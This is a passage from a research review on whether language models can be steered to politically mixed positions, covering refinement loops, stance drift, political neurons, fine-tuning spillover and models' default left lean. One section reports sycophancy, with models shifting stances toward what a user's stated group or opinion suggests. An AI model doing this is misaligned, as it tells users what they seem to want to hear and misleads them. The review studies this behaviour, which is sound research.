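That result probably understates how well refinement would work for target positions. The models didn't know the criteria, whereas a model with a mixed target has both positions in its instructions. Lee and colleagues also gave two models the complete checklist but no advice on how to fix their responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% with its first revision and reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.7% to 45.0%, peaked at 49.5% and ended at 48.2%.

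Most of that first jump must come from receiving the checklist for the first time. A model with target positions already has them when it writes its first answer, so it can't gain in the same way. The later turns, in which the two models gained 5 and 3 points, are a better guide.

In a breakdown for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the rates changed sharply between revisions. The breakdown appears to count checklist items, since about 45% were correct at first but only 8% of whole responses passed. In the first revision, 6% of correct items became wrong and 3% of wrong items were corrected. In the second, 43% of correct items became wrong and 14% of wrong items were corrected. The share of correct items fell to 33%, compared with the 43% predicted from the first revision's rates. The constant rates that Yang and colleagues found therefore don't always hold, and a loop that barely changes accuracy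 in one round can lower it substantially in the next.

After its first turn, the model also generated about 70% fewer reasoning tokens (the pieces of text it produces while thinking). By the third turn, it was mostly confirming that its previous answer looked consistent.

Refinement can break as many answers as it fixes, even in code, where errors are easier to detect. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), models wrote programs to solve combinatorial problems and refined them for up to four rounds. In one of four settings, 89 problem instances became correct and 99 became wrong. The other three settings gained between 1.4 and 3.5 points, almost entirely from instances where the first program had crashed or produced output in the wrong format. The refinement loop can detect these failures without judging whether the answer is right.

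Repeated revision also exposes the model to its own earlier mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compares it with majority voting, where a model answers the same question several times from scratch and the most common answer is chosen. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models most affected by errors in its prompt, gradually lost accuracy through revision but steadily gained accuracy through voting.

Fresh attempts might also work for mixed targets. If each attempt has a 70% chance of reaching both targets and attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 97% of the time. The system would still need a checker that can identify the successful attempt, and extra attempts wouldn't help a model that always misses the same target.

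### Reflection on ratings and opinions

Mathematics and coding problems have right answers that a model can sometimes work out by checking. A stance has to match an instruction, and how strongly a text argues for it is partly a matter of judgement. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found that reflection did more harm on a task that relied on judgement. They asked five models and a group of people to read a film review and guess the reviewer's rating from one to ten. Each model and person then saw their first guess again and could change it.

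After revision, the squared error of all five models rose by 5% to 29%, while the average person's fell by 18%. People had more room to improve, since their average error started at 2.43, compared with 1.78 for the models. Both ended at about 2.0. But the three most accurate people started at 1.60 and still improved to 1.21. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, the models' accuracy hardly changed. Tao and colleagues report the same general pattern for two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

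They suggest that the second guesses drifted towards the models' default ratings, although they can't rule out other causes, such as anchoring on the first answer. The models often improved people's guesses when revising them, but those guesses had been worse on average than the models' own, so a pull towards the models' default ratings would have helped. If political stances behave the same way, refinement could pull a model away from the half of a mixed target that is further from its default position. The comparison is limited, however, because a model rating films is guessing someone else's opinion and has no instruction that tells it the right answer.

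In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a short argument for an assigned stance on a debate proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax". In a separate call, the same model read the argument and rated the argument's stance on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the assigned stance more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 59% of the time.

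The drift usually made a stance stronger, from "agree" to "agree strongly", without changing its side, so most of it would not count as a missed target in the left-or-right sense. Among arguments that began on one side, about 2% ended on the opposite side with GPT-5.4, about 12% with GPT-4o-mini, and more than a fifth with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Exaggerating one half of a mixed target might still disturb the other half, but this study did not test this because it assigned only one stance at a time.

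In an added reflection step, the model compared its draft with the assigned stance and revised it if they didn't match. The second call checked its reading of the argument in a similar way. This is the closest available test of a refinement round on a target position. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 58.6%. GPT-5.4's rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, then to 63.7% when the prompt described an impartial reviewer, and to 77.5% with more reasoning.

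Accuracy improved overall, but some errors became more common. With the two reflection prompts, the share of "agree" stances that ended on the disagree side rose from 8% to 25%. More reasoning cut that share to 1% but also lowered success on neutral stances from 72% to 61%. Fixing one kind of error therefore created another, though the two errors affected different starting stances, not two halves of a mixed target. The result with more reasoning is still encouraging for current models because the worst kind of error almost disappeared.

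Some of the drift came from the model misreading the stance of arguments, rather than from how it wrote them. On one proposition, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments. When the assigned stance was "disagree", the people's majority label was never "disagree strongly", but GPT-5.4 consistently chose it. Overall, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority label 47% of the time, compared with 74% for individual people. A checker that misreads arguments this often would send correct answers back for revision, and each unnecessary revision could make them wrong.

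Longer conversations alone don't seem to move a model's politics much. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through four-stage role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The average change from the first stage to the last was 0.6 points, and the largest was 8.4. But these scores measured each model's own political lean, and a model can keep a steady lean while losing an assigned stance.

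### When refinement works

Refinement works much better when someone tells the model what is wrong. In the guided version of Lee and colleagues' test, each turn listed the criteria that the previous response had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns, and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 79.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached only 30.1%.

When the feedback covered only half of the criteria, models improved on those and made little progress on the others. A refinement loop for mixed targets should therefore give feedback on every issue in every round, including those that are already right, because the model may otherwise change them.

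Even good feedback has diminishing returns. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), models wrote database queries and revised them using feedback on specific errors. Accuracy generally rose with more rounds of refinement, but for the strongest models it levelled off or fell slightly after the third. In some cases, a model invented a database table early on and kept refining the query around it instead of removing the table. The paper recommends a moderate limit on the number of rounds.

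Training can improve revision too. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to critique and revise their answers against written principles, and compares them with models only prompted to do so. When both versions had revised their answers, the trained version won 55% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the model. The principles were held out from training, which makes the result more relevant to a user with an unusual combination of views.

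Another approach is to let the model propose any revision but accept only those that pass a test. If the test is perfect, revision never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and accuracy in the model above approaches 100%. Starting from 80% with a repair rate of 0.30, accuracy would be 86%, 90% and 93% after the first three rounds. In *Instruct-of-Reflection* (2025), GPT-3.5 improved steadily on mathematics problems when the researchers used the correct answers to count only revisions that fixed wrong answers. Without the correct answers, its accuracy was unstable and sometimes fell.

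*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system for household assistants. CLIPR asks a user a few questions and turns the replies into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It uses the rules to choose between actions and records whether the user accepts each choice. If accuracy drops unusually far below its average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on past decisions.

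In a test of this safeguard, a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers. The system accepted 8 of 33 proposed revisions across three datasets. Accuracy was between 2 and 11 percentage points higher with the safeguard than without it. In a separate test, the system began with rules that contradicted the user's preferences, and its feedback loop significantly improved on those rules in all three datasets.

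CLIPR's rule checks overall accuracy, so it would need to change to protect a mixed target. Suppose a value description gets 6 of 10 immigration answers and 9 of 10 military answers right. A revision that changes these scores to 10 and 6 raises the total from 15 to 16, so CLIPR would accept it despite the large drop on military questions. A stricter rule would accept a revision only if accuracy doesn't fall on either issue. It would need enough test questions on each issue to distinguish a real loss from chance, or it would reject many useful revisions.

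A less strict alternative is to keep several versions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model rewrites the instructions for different personas, and the system keeps any rewrite that is useful on at least part of a development set. One version of the search also merges rewrites with complementary strengths. For a mixed target, it could keep one description that works well on immigration and another that works well on the military, then combine them. The merged description would still need to be tested on both issues, because combining the two positions is the difficult step for models.

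## The view that the two targets send conflicting signals

Models may have trouble combining two positions because they have learned which opinions go together. A model learns by predicting text, and it predicts better if it can infer the writer's politics. Someone who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is less likely than average to want a bigger defence budget. An instruction to go left on immigration is therefore also evidence that the military answer should be left-wing, while an instruction to go right on the military is evidence against supporting a path to citizenship. The two instructions conflict when the target is mixed and reinforce each other when it is matched.

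This evidence is fairly weak, because many real people hold mixed views even when positions on two issues are correlated. An explicit instruction on the military should override the hint, because it settles the question the hint was about. The explanation therefore works only if models also keep using the hint after the instruction has made it irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues made this claim about group labels, arguing that models overgeneralise from a label such as "liberal", so a persona described as a liberal who wants more military spending sounds like a typical liberal. Their results fit this well, since the labels distorted the personas more on stances where liberals and conservatives disagreed more.

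One part of their data fits this view less well. Adding an incongruous label to a stance cut the models' correct answers from about 11 for every wrong one to about 3. If a congruous label had helped as much as an incongruous one hurt, accuracy would have risen to about 97%, but it reached only 92.5%. Some of the remaining errors may have causes that no label can fix. Unless that explains the gap, incongruous labels hurt more than congruous ones help, which we wouldn't expect if a label were simply one more piece of evidence.

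The pull could arise in two ways. A model might infer from one instruction what kind of person it should write as, and then answer everything else as that person would. Or the same parts of the network might affect its stance on many issues, so that a change meant for one issue also shifts its stance on the others. Researchers can test the second possibility directly by finding those parts and changing them.

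### Neurons that affect several topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such parts in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each. Their method had five steps:

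1. They trained two copies of a model on one topic, one on the left-wing answers and the other on the right-wing answers.
2. They ran both copies on the same text and recorded the activation of each neuron in the feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time.
3. They scored each neuron by the typical size of the difference between the two copies (the square root of the mean squared difference).
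4. They kept roughly the top 5% of neurons and repeated the process for the other five topics.
5. They called the neurons that made all six lists *general political neurons*, and the remaining neurons on each list *topic-specific neurons*.

General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so nearly nine-tenths of the neurons that reacted most to political training on one topic also reacted most to training on the other five.

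The scoring may exaggerate this overlap because it doesn't adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. A neuron with unusually large activations could appear on every list for reasons unrelated to politics. "Topic-specific" is also a loose term, because a neuron on five of the six lists would count as specific to each of those five topics.

To test whether these neurons influence a model's stance, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*. They gave a question to the copy with right-wing training and recorded those neurons' activations, then inserted them into the original model while it answered the same question. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer as left-wing (−1) or right-wing (+1), and they averaged the labels to get a stance score. The original models leaned left on almost every topic, so a shift to the right would be easy to see.

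Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across all topics, and also on two political questionnaires that the researchers hadn't used to find the neurons. Patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic, with small changes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts. The general group had almost seven times as many neurons as each topic-specific group, which could explain part of the contrast.

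The preprint places most of these neurons in the top layers of the network, whereas the version Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 places them in the middle and later layers. In either case, the model has already processed much of the prompt by those layers.

### How much fine-tuning spillover remains

Zhang and colleagues also measured spillover from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. They trained each model on right-wing answers about one topic and measured how far its stance moved on the other five. They then repeated the training with the general neurons frozen, a method they call InhibitFT, and with randomly chosen neurons frozen as a control.

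The table averages their results over the six training topics. The unit is the stance score, which runs from −1 to +1.

| Model | Spillover, ordinary training | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |
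| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |

These are large effects. When an answer switches sides, its score changes by 2, so a shift of 0.63 means about 31 in every 100 answers switched. This happened on topics that weren't in the training data, a kind of spillover that Chen and colleagues, who built the dataset, had already reported in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 20%, which matches the drop of about 0.2 points on the stance scale in three of the four models. Freezing the general neurons reduced the spillover by 33% to 40% of its original size, so most of it remained. The stance on the trained topic still shifted about as much as before, and automatic measures of grammar and relevance hardly changed.

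Results also varied by topic. After training on immigration, freezing the general neurons reduced spillover by 40% in Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 9% in Qwen2.5 3B.

Another result fits less well with the idea that general neurons are the main route for spillover. When the researchers relaxed their cut-off from the top 5% to the top 25%, they froze more neurons, yet average spillover in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.42 to 0.58, close to the 0.63 of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wider cut-off separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But all the neurons frozen under the narrower cut-off were still frozen, so the extra spillover must have come through changes elsewhere. With fewer neurons available for training, the model may have learned the right-wing answers by changing other parts that also affect several topics.

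InhibitFT freezes a neuron's output weights and biases, but the neuron's activation can still change because training can alter earlier parts of the network that feed into it. This may be another reason so much spillover remained.

These experiments show that training a model on one political topic can shift its positions on others, and that a fairly small group of neurons contributes to this spillover. They don't show how much the spillover contributes to models missing mixed targets, because Zhang and colleagues never trained a model to move left on one topic and right on another. They also changed the models through training, whereas most of the tests in earlier sections used prompts.

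### Political concepts in different layers

If a model represented all politics on a single left-right scale, mixed targets would be almost impossible. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested four dimensions instead (economic, diplomatic, civil and social). For each dimension, they compared a model's activations on left-wing and right-wing statements and calculated a *concept vector*, the direction in its activations that best separates the two sides.

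In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, some of these directions overlapped unexpectedly. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 in layer 8 between the vectors for economic equality, which they count as left-wing, and civil authority, which they count as right-wing. By layer 28, the correlation fell to −0.17. They call the early overlap a *concept confound* and conclude that the model separates the concepts as it processes the text.

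This confound does not support the conflicting-signals view. If economic equality and civil authority point in the same direction, pushing a model towards one should also push it towards the other, which would make an authoritarian-left target easier to reach. But Debevc and colleagues found that their models did worst on the social half of that target. The early layers also contained some expected overlaps between left-wing concepts on different dimensions.

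The figure of 0.85 may not be reliable either. The method finds the line along which the activations vary most, and the researchers must then decide which end is left-wing. In the early layers, the left-wing and right-wing statements they plotted almost completely overlapped, so they could easily choose the wrong end. Reversing one of the two vectors would turn 0.85 into −0.85, which would link economic equality with civil liberty instead.

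The later layers give better evidence that models can separate different kinds of political opinion. On statements from questionnaires that Hu and colleagues hadn't used for training, vectors for individual dimensions classified opinions more accurately than a single left-right vector did. This suggests that the models represent politics along more than one dimension.

However, this separation might not help with the immigration and military example. Hu and colleagues put immigration and foreign policy in the same dimension, which runs from an international outlook to a national one. Military spending isn't one of their 17 topics but would probably belong there too, so separating that dimension from economics wouldn't separate the two issues.

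Models can also have shared directions that aren't about left and right. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements. A single direction in its activations had a correlation of 0.89 with its answers. Pushing the activations along that direction also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines.

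"Supports citizenship" and "supports higher military spending" are on the same side of a support-oppose axis, although they are a politically mixed pair. If this axis interferes with target positions, changing "supports higher military spending" to "opposes defence cuts" could affect accuracy without changing the politics. Testing both wordings would help separate the effect of political conflict from that of a general pull towards agreeing or disagreeing.

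### When a user's identity and opinion disagree

Experiments with prompts provide evidence closer to Liu and colleagues' claim about group labels. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question and asked them to comment. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had increased investment in renewable energy but raised costs for factories.

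Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups from Pew Research Center's 2021 typology, others included a left-wing or right-wing opinion in the first person, and some did both. Three judge models rated each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured how far it moved from the response to the news item alone.

The group description alone moved all 13 models towards the politics they associate with that group. The users hadn't given any opinion on the question, so the models must have inferred one. This is good evidence for the first half of the conflicting-signals view, that models use information about a person's politics to infer their other opinions.

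The evidence that this continues after the user has stated a view is more mixed. The average size of the shift was between 5.4 and 6.4 points when the group and the opinion were on the same side, and between 3.9 and 5.0 when they were on opposite sides. Conflict would be expected to produce a smaller shift, but the shift was about as small, between 3.7 and 4.7, when the user belonged to a centrist group.

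These averages are hard to interpret because they ignore direction. A four-point move towards the user's opinion counts the same as a four-point move away from it and towards the group's usual position. The conflict condition may therefore have done more harm than the averages show.

In some cases, the group description clearly outweighed the user's opinion. When a user from the Committed Conservatives group gave a left-wing opinion, GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8 points to the right and Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9. But Kimi K2.5 also tended to move against a user's opinion when there was no group description, so the description may not explain its whole shift.

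Which signal is stronger depends heavily on the model. Models that were most sensitive to group descriptions were generally least sensitive to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was one of the least sensitive to group descriptions and the most sensitive to opinions. If this pattern extends to instructions, the same mixed persona could be easy for one model and hard for another.

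Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The effects of that persona and the two user signals were mostly additive. Interactions between them explained no more than 4.2% of the variation in any model's stance scores, and usually less than 2%. This suggests that a right-wing persona and a left-wing user both shift a model's stance, in opposite directions, rather than one overriding the other.

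This task differs from the persona tests because nobody instructed the models to share the user's opinion. Moving towards that opinion is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The judges also agreed less in the conditions with both signals. In a check on 100 of those responses, their average ratings correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures for particular models.

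### What rewarding coherence would do to mixed views

Learned correlations between opinions can also be useful. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used them to infer a group's views without asking anyone in it. The method started with a persona such as "Republican" and random answers to a list of survey questions. It then changed one answer at a time, mostly keeping changes that made the set more coherent, meaning that a language model could better predict each answer from all the others.

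A chat model then used the finished answers as examples in its prompt to predict the group's views on new questions. On OpinionQA, a benchmark of US survey questions, Llama 3.1 70B reached 81.9% accuracy with these examples, 81.0% with the group's real majority answers, and 69.5% with no examples.

To test whether coherence itself mattered, Mahbub and colleagues made another set of examples that was equally accurate but less coherent. The model's accuracy on OpinionQA was about eight points lower with this set than with the coherent one.

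This could be a problem for people with mixed views. Their real answers are harder to predict from one another, so a model might learn less from them even when every answer is correct. A system that also rewards coherence, such as a refinement loop with a coherence-seeking checker, might even "correct" their unusual answers.

The results for political independents are only a rough guide to this risk. On OpinionQA, the method inferred 76% of independents' majority answers correctly, compared with 89% for Democrats and 90% for Republicans. The examples significantly improved predictions for both parties but not for independents. But the method doesn't always fail for independents, whose average score on a test of open-ended answers rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5.

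Independents as a group also differ from an individual with mixed views. A group can look inconsistent because its members disagree with each other, even if each member's own views fit a familiar pattern. Mahbub and colleagues studied groups and left individual users to future work, so the harm to people with mixed views is still an inference.

A second experiment shows that the most coherent set of answers isn't always the most accurate. For the three countries where the method had done worst, the researchers replaced the model's least certain guesses with real survey answers, four per country. They kept those answers fixed while the method worked out the rest again. Accuracy improved in all three countries, by more than 30 points for Nigeria, while coherence fell.

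The same safeguard could protect a user's stated views. A system could keep what the user has said about immigration and defence unchanged, and use coherence only to fill in issues they haven't mentioned. Checking only the model's least certain guesses with the user would help less, because a wrong guess might have high confidence. If the model predicts with high confidence that a supporter of citizenship wants defence cuts, the system would never check that guess with the user.

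### Political changes without a left-right pattern

On the strongest form of the conflicting-signals view, a change in one opinion will move others in the same political direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found political changes that didn't follow this pattern. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite sports teams from coastal US states and another to name teams from the South. Each training set had just under 100 examples, none about politics.

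Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, but both mostly changed in the same way. When he asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions, both copies' answers supported gun rights more than the original model's did, and they also supported abortion. Both often rated support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, whereas the original rated it at 5. But they sometimes rated support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original almost always rated it at 9.

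This is a weak test of whether political opinions affect one another, because a person's favourite team is a poor guide to their politics. Terry also suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions in the first place, or just made them less coherent. When he asked them to explain unusual ratings, some answers were nonsense and others contradicted the rating. One southern response explaining a rating of 1 for gay marriage called marriage equality a basic human right.

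The study is more useful as a warning about how to measure spillover. Zhang and colleagues' spillover score counts movement in either direction, so scattered changes like those in Terry's models would also raise it. Their patching results are better evidence for a political link because those answers moved consistently to the right. Future studies of spillover should report its direction on each topic and include a control model with equally narrow but non-political training.

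Another objection is that unsteered models already give answers with mixed political leanings. In Zhang and colleagues' test, for example, Llama 3.2 3B's answers leaned slightly right on crime and left on the other five topics. This shouldn't happen if learned correlations forced every opinion to one side. The result rules out a rigid link between opinions, but not a moderate one.

### Why spillover makes separate control harder but not impossible

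A simple calculation shows how a moderate pull could produce misses on mixed targets while still leaving them within reach. Suppose that a push of strength 1 on one issue moves the stance on that issue by 1, and moves the other stance by *s* in the same political direction. To move both stances by 1, each push needs this strength:

- **Matched target:** 1/(1 + *s*)
- **Mixed target:** 1/(1 − *s*)

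If *s* is 0.2, a mixed target needs pushes of 1.25 and a matched one needs pushes of 0.83, so the mixed target's pushes are 1.5 times as large. If *s* is 0.5, the pushes are 2 and 0.67, so the mixed target's are three times as large. A mixed target is impossible only if *s* is 1, meaning the two stances always move together.

The results on real models better fit a value below 1. Topic-specific neurons mainly affected their own topic, and freezing the general neurons reduced spillover without undoing the intended change. In Liu and colleagues' test, the personas with incongruous labels still hit their target about three-quarters of the time.

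The calculation assumes no limit on the strength of a push, but in practice there is one. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B to the right by adding a concept vector to its activations, and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. At strength 1.5, its answer supported inheritance hesitantly. At 2, it fully endorsed inheritance, and at 2.5 its sentences became incoherent. This is only one question and one model, but it shows that a push that works can be only slightly weaker than one that makes the text incoherent. A matched target might need a push within the usable range, while a mixed target on the same two issues needs one beyond it.

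## The view that the model's default leanings cause the misses

A model's default leanings may explain misses on mixed targets more simply than interference between the two halves does. A model leans one way on most issues before anyone gives it a target, and an instruction that opposes this lean requires a larger change in its answers than one that agrees with it. Suppose a model leans left on both immigration and military spending, and a user asks it to lean left on immigration and right on the military. The model can follow its default on immigration but has to depart from it on military spending. It therefore misses the military target more often, and would do so even if the user had not mentioned immigration.

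Unlike the conflicting-signals view, this one predicts which half of a mixed target the model will miss. It also explains why the same target might be easy for one model and hard for another, since their defaults may differ. It assumes no link between the two issues, only the kind of lean that researchers have already found in many models.

### What defaults alone would predict

Defaults can make mixed targets harder than left-left ones, but they should make right-right targets harder still. Take a model that reaches left-wing targets 95% of the time and right-wing ones 75% of the time, on each of two issues. If its misses are independent, its joint accuracy is:

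- **Left on both:** 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%
- **Left on one, right on the other:** 0.95 × 0.75 = 71%
- **Right on both:** 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%

Mixed targets are only 2 points harder than the average of both matched targets, and per-issue accuracy is 85% in both cases. They look 19 points harder when compared only with left-left targets.

For any such model, the gap in average joint accuracy is half the product of two differences, which are its left-wing accuracy minus its right-wing accuracy on each issue. Here that is 0.20 × 0.20 / 2 = 0.02, or 2 points. With accuracies of 99% and 50%, the gap would be 12 points. If the model leans left on one issue and right on the other, the product is negative, so mixed targets are easier on average.

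A stronger default could therefore explain a larger gap. But no default explains the 16.6-point gap in Liu and colleagues' persona test, because a model's default on each issue was the same whichever label the persona had.

### Where the defaults lie

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked more than 40 models to answer 46 policy questions as if they were US voters. The questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, so the researchers could place models and voters on the same left-right scale. Every model fell on the Democratic side. Dropping the instruction to pretend to be a voter changed the answers no more than rewording it did.

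The models' default lean varied by issue. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. On immigration, gun control and taxes, most were between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. If these leanings cause the misses, a right-wing target on immigration should be easier to reach than one on healthcare.

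Some models also have mixed defaults. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. A mixed target of "left on immigration, right on policing" therefore agrees with both of its defaults, while "left on both" opposes its default on policing. Among the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared issue by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate, so the easiest mixed target may differ between models. Steering the models towards pairs of positions like these would have been a good test of the default view, but the researchers didn't do this.

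There is less evidence on the military. Defence was not one of the survey's named issue areas, but Aldahoul and colleagues also gave five other models about 1,000 political prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Three judge models labelled the responses as liberal, conservative or neutral. On the 90 prompts about war and the military, Grok 4.1 Fast was the only model that leaned conservative, by 5.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence about the running example, because the judges often disagreed and a prompt about war may not be about military spending.

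To measure how one-sided the survey answers were, the researchers scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. It is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they split evenly.

| Group | Variance | Equivalent split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models (average) | 0.60 | 82% to 18% |
| Strong partisans (average) | 0.61 | 81% to 19% |
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73% to 27% |

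A typical model's defaults are therefore about as one-sided as a strong partisan's views. The median voter holds a more even mix of positions, so an assistant that relied on its defaults would often misjudge what that voter thinks.

The lean also seems to depend on whether the model can tell which side is liberal. Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to decide Supreme Court cases, whose descriptions rarely show which outcome is liberal. The median variance on a similar measure was 0.99, and the models sided with each party's appointees almost equally often.

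### How training produces the lean

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then turn it into an *instruction-tuned model* by training it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to both versions of three models. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged −3.06, tuning moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. All three tuned versions scored about −2.75, and Llama moved least because its base version already leaned left.

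Tuning also made the answers more one-sided. The base models' answers were at least as mixed as the median voter's, while the tuned models' answers were about as uniform as a strong partisan's. This suggests that much of the lean comes from tuning rather than from the political balance of the original training text.

A base model could also appear near the centre because it has no clear positions. The researchers excluded a fourth model whose base version always chose the first option, and they checked that the other three gave mostly the same answers when the options were reversed. But that check would not catch a model that tended to support whatever proposal it was shown. If some base models did this, their apparent moderation would be partly an artefact, and tuning would have caused less of the change than it seems.

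Developers may not have intended the lean. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that training models to be truthful can make them lean left. They also suggest that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. Their own data can't show which explanation is right.

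Tuning also affects how easily models can be steered. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama 2 Chat models, which were trained with human feedback, took the target stance 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for related models trained only on example answers. The difference was larger for typically liberal stances than for typically conservative ones. However, the two groups of models had different training data, so the feedback may not be the cause.

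The Llama 2 Chat models show this asymmetry in the immigration half of the running example but not in the military half. They hit the target for a path to citizenship 12 points more often than the target for border enforcement. But they were slightly better at arguing for a larger military than for a smaller one, which we would not expect if they leaned left in general.

### Evidence that defaults make steering harder

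IssueBench tests the link between defaults and steering most directly. Röttger and colleagues collected 212 issues from real conversations with chatbots and combined them with 1,000 writing requests, such as "write a blog about". Each issue had neutral, positive and negative versions ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). Eight models wrote five responses to every prompt. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also rated all the responses on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative.

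The neutral version shows the model's default leaning, and the positive and negative versions show how well the model can be steered. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote only positive texts about an issue by default, the more often it did so when asked for a positive text (correlation 0.74), and the less often it wrote only negative texts when asked for a negative one (−0.65). The reverse held for issues it wrote about negatively by default. Röttger and colleagues conclude that stronger defaults are harder to overcome.

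These correlations are large, but most of the failures behind them were mild. With negative wording, GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly negative texts on at least 197 of the 212 issues, and it did not write mainly positive texts on any issue. On 86 issues, most of its texts were negative but also mentioned something positive. A user who wanted an uncompromising case for a bigger defence budget might get one that includes a point for the other side. The left-or-right scoring used in most tests of mixed targets would still count that text as a hit.

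The issues themselves may also explain part of the correlation. About 25 of the 212 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Models readily write against these and resist writing in favour of them, which strengthens the correlation without being evidence about contested politics. Other issues, such as helping the homeless, have few obvious arguments against them. The texts that gave a model its positive default would also contain little material for a negative essay, so the default would predict the difficulty of writing one without causing it.

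"Positive" doesn't always mean left-wing either. Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with US voters on 20 of the issues, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17. But they calculated the correlations across all 212 issues, and only for GPT-4o-mini. The other models probably show a similar link, because all eight had very similar defaults. However, they weren't equally steerable, and two of the smallest consistently took the requested side on only about 58% of issues.

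### Why another test found almost no link

Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result. They measured each model's default by giving it the original survey question and calculating the probability of each answer. Models were easier to steer towards the stance they had favoured in 51.5% of cases, barely more than chance. Across all models and stances, the default explained only 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018), although the link was statistically significant (p = 0.033).

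Röttger and colleagues measured default and steered answers with the same writing task, while Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for the default and written statements for the steering. Models often express different views in the two formats. A weak link between a model's multiple-choice answers and its steered writing could therefore mean that the multiple-choice answers are a poor measure of how it writes by default, rather than that defaults don't matter.

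Scoring could also hide the effect of a default. Suppose a default triples the odds of one side over the other. The table shows how often a model would then reach its target, depending on the odds that the instruction alone would produce.

| Odds from the instruction alone | Target agrees with default | Target opposes default |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 92% | 57% |
| 100 to 1 | 99.7% | 97% |

The same default lowers the score by 35 points in the first row and by under 3 in the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached every political target in Liu and colleagues' test when given the stance alone, so its scores couldn't show any effect of its defaults. With IssueBench's five-point scale, researchers can still measure a difference when a model takes the requested side every time but hedges more on some issues.

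The choice of issues matters too. Liu and colleagues chose stances that divide Americans by politics, race or gender, which excluded extreme cases such as domestic violence. A narrower range of defaults would lower the correlation even if each default had the same effect. They also prompted models to write as a particular person, and a model's defaults may affect its output less when it writes as someone else. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

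Liu and colleagues chose issues more relevant to mixed political targets, but IssueBench measures defaults better. Together, the two studies suggest that defaults affect how forcefully a model argues more than which side it takes, at least when the instruction is clear.

### Value preferences in dilemmas

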